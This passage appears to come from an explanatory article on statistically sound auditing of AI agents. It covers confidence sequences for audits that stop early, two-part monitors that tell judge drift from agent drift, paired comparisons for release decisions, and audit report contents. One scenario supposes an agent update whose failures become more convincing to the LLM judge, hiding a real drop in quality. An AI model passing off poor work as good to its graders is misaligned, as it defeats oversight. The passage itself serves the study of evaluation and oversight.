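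*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends the same kind of estimator and gives the main reason to trust it, which is that the evaluator set each item's chance of being labeled. Analysts usually have to guess why some labels are missing.

### Looking at the results early

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the guarantee of an ordinary 95% interval holds for a number of labels fixed in advance and can fail when the data determine when to stop. This is a risk in audits of live work, where it is tempting to check the interval every day and stop labelling once it looks decisive.

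The estimate changes as labels come in, so every check of the interval is another chance for it to miss the true rate. Someone who stops as soon as the interval clears a threshold is more likely to stop at one of those misses. Even ten equally spaced checks raise the chance of at least one miss from 5% to about 19%.

Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recalculated the interval after every attempt, up to 3,000. The ordinary interval contained the true rate every time it was calculated in only 53.5% of the audits. That figure applies to a team that could stop after any attempt, and it would be higher for a team that looked once a week.

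A confidence sequence is a series of intervals designed to contain the true rate at every look with 95% probability. In the same simulation, it did so in 99.5% of the audits. One way to build it is to test each possible true rate $\theta$ with an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against $\theta$. After each attempt, the gambler's money is multiplied by

$$1 + \lambda\,(x_i - \theta)$$

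where $x_i$ is the term in square brackets in the formula above and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If $\theta$ is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The interval contains every rate against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 dollars. Ameur and colleagues average over bets of several sizes in both directions, so that rates that are too high or too low can both be ruled out.

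Statisticians call the gambler's running total an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026) also uses e-processes to evaluate language models. Each attempt's chance of being labelled and the predictions may change during the audit, but only in response to earlier attempts.

An interval that lets you stop at any time is wider than an ordinary one. Ameur and colleagues report that theirs was wider at the last look but don't say by how much. A standard large-sample version, tuned for a planned number of labels, is about 1.55 times as wide as the ordinary interval at that number. In the running example, the margin would grow from 4.7 points to about 7.4, and getting it back to 4.7 would take roughly 2.4 times as many labels. In the betting version, evidence also builds up slowly when the minimum labelling chance is very small, such as 2%, because $\lambda$ has to be smaller than that minimum to keep the gambler's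 money from becoming negative.

In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of human labels needed by labelling more of the items whose human labels are hard to predict. On votes from Chatbot Arena, their confidence sequence needed about 870 human labels to reach a width of ten points, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. An ordinary 95% interval of that width needs at most 385 random labels and no model judge, if someone fixes the number in advance. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that being able to stop at any time can require more extra labels than a model judge saves.

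Many teams don't need that freedom and can fix the number of labels beforehand, then calculate the interval once. If they want to check the results at five equally spaced points, they can use 2.41 instead of 1.96 in the margin formula. This keeps the chance that any of the five intervals misses the true value at about 5%, and makes each interval only 23% wider.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes the opposing, Bayesian view that the stopping rule doesn't matter. A Bayesian analysis combines a prior opinion about the true rate with the data, and the result is the same whether the analyst stopped on a whim or by plan. That result is the right degree of belief for someone who accepts the prior, but it doesn't guarantee how often the intervals will contain a fixed true rate. Readers of an audit report may not share the prior, so a guarantee of how often the intervals contain the true rate is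 easier to defend to them. For descriptive work, the paper recommends stopping when the interval is narrow enough, which is also usually less risky than stopping when the result looks good.

Neither approach works if the agent changes partway through. The confidence sequence requires a fixed true rate, so its guarantee covers only one frozen agent, and the team has to start a new sequence after an update. The guarantee also requires independently drawn tasks, so it doesn't cover related ones, such as many from the same repository.

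### A changed judge or a changed agent

When an agent's judged success rate drops from 70% to 60%, the agent may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. Companies that host models can change them without notice. A simple check is to have the current judge grade a fixed set of stored outputs that people have already labelled. If its verdicts shift by more than they usually vary between runs, the judge has changed.

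Yitao Li (not Jiapeng Li, who studied the coding-agent upgrades) built a two-part monitor on this principle in *Who Drifted* (2026). The main part tracks the scores of new work, and the second tracks the judge's scores on the stored outputs. If the second part raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the main part does, the monitor attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the system.

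Li tested it on streams of 1,200 chatbot replies with a change after the first 300. In one test, the change was a real switch of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores. With 200 stored outputs, one of them rescored for every five new items, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs, typically about 500 items after it happened. With 50 stored outputs, one rescored for every 20 new items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs. It never wrongly attributed the change to the system in these runs, but that was partly because the main monitor looks only for falling scores and the new judge raised them.

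A stricter judge prompt was a harder test because scores fell as if the replies had become worse. The monitor correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs when it waited up to 300 items for the second alarm, and in 91 of 120 when it waited only 50. Waiting longer delays the diagnosis, but the delay does less harm than rolling back a healthy product because the judge changed.

Rerunning a test during monitoring makes false alarms more likely. In the same study, a conventional test at the 5% level, rerun after every stored output, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

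Jiapeng Li points out that fixed outputs show whether the judge is stable, not whether it is right about new work.

In the running example, suppose an update lowers the true rate from 59% to 50%, and the new failures are more convincing, which raises the false acceptance rate from 34% to 45%. The judged rate would still be 70%. Yitao Li's two monitors would raise an alarm only by chance, because the main one treats the strong judge's scores as the truth. A new audit with 440 well-divided expert labels would usually reveal the nine-point drop.

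| What changed | Verdicts on fixed outputs | Expert labels on new work |
|---|---|---|
| The judge became stricter | Change | The true rate is steady, but the error rates change |
| The agent became worse | Stay the same | The true rate falls |
| The agent's failures became more convincing | Stay the same | The false acceptance rate rises |

A sensible routine therefore includes both checks. Fixed outputs are easy to regrade every day because they require no new labels, and fresh expert labels are needed after each update to the agent and at regular intervals in between.

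### Deciding whether to release a new version

A team choosing between two versions of an agent can measure the difference in their performance more efficiently by running both on the same randomly drawn tasks than by auditing each version separately. Experts label both results for each task without knowing which version produced them. Arawjo likewise advises that any paired comparison have a human label for every sampled item under every condition.

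Suppose experts label 100 such pairs. The versions have the same result on 75 tasks, only the new version succeeds on 15, and only the old one succeeds on 10. The new version leads by five points, with a margin of error of about ten points, so the team still can't tell which is better.

Comparing versions of an agent on the same tasks narrows the interval because the versions tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. Across Jiapeng Li's pairs of coding agents, the correlation between the two agents' results was about 0.61. At that correlation, the interval is about 38% narrower than it would be with the same number of labeled attempts on different tasks.

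Adding a model judge's verdicts helped much less. With 80 labelled tasks, the tuned form of prediction-powered inference narrowed the average interval by 5%, from 14.9 points with the labels alone to 14.2. The untuned difference estimator widened it to 19.8 points. On AgentRewardBench, where the labels came from experts instead of tests, the tuned form narrowed the interval by 13%.

The gain is small because the judges' verdicts are a weak guide to the difference between two versions. On the coding tasks, the median correlation between the judged and labelled differences was 0.21, which squares to about 0.05. Arawjo suggests dropping a judge when the squared correlation is below 0.2, so by that rule the judge wasn't worth using. AgentRewardBench's median of 0.46 squares to about 0.21, which only just passes.

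Before collecting labels, a team can estimate how many it needs. If $s$ is the share of tasks on which only one version succeeds, $\Delta$ the true difference and $\rho$ the correlation just described, then an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level requires about

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(s-\Delta^2)(1-\rho^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

tasks. With $s$ at 25% and a true difference of five points, that is 778 tasks without a judge and 613 with one whose correlation is 0.46, and each task needs two labels. A ten-point difference would take only about 190 tasks without a judge.

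If the conclusion concerns only a fixed pool of 500 tasks, labelling 305 of them is enough to detect the five-point difference without a judge, because so few remain unlabelled. But a release decision normally depends on which version will be better on future work.

The tuned intervals are also less reliable in very small audits. With 20 labelled tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 90% of the time, partly because the weight given to the judge also has to be estimated from those tasks. Li suggests treating 40 tasks as a rough minimum and using the judge mainly to decide which comparisons to audit.

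### What an audit report must state

Readers can check or reuse an audit only if the report states how the sample relates to the work. For the running example, it could read as follows:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Target work | All 10,000 attempts by one named version of the agent in one month, with the types of task |
| Grader | The version, prompt and input, and whether any of them changed during the month |
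| Sampling chances | 2% of accepted attempts and 10% of rejected ones, drawn by software when each attempt finished |
| Labels | 112 of 140 accepted attempts were good, and 30 of 300 rejected ones |
| Hidden from experts | The grader's verdict, the sampling group, the agent's version and other experts' labels |
| True rate | 59% (95% interval 54.3% to 63.7%) |
| False acceptance rate | 34% (27% to 42%) |
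| False rejection rate | 5.1% (3.6% to 7.1%) |
| Stopping rule | 440 labels, fixed in advance, with one calculation at the end |
| Exclusions | The number of sampled attempts without a usable label, by verdict, and the reasons |

If the team could not sample some attempts at random, Arawjo advises saying so. Experts could not label work they were not allowed to see, such as attempts containing private customer data. The report should either leave that work out of the target work or allow for any success rate from 0% to 100% on it.

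Sampled attempts that the experts could not judge need similar treatment. Each accepted attempt in the sample stands for 50 others, so if seven of the 140 had no usable label, the estimate of the true rate could vary by 3.5 points depending on what those labels would have been. Seven missing labels among the rejected attempts would change it by at most 0.7 points.
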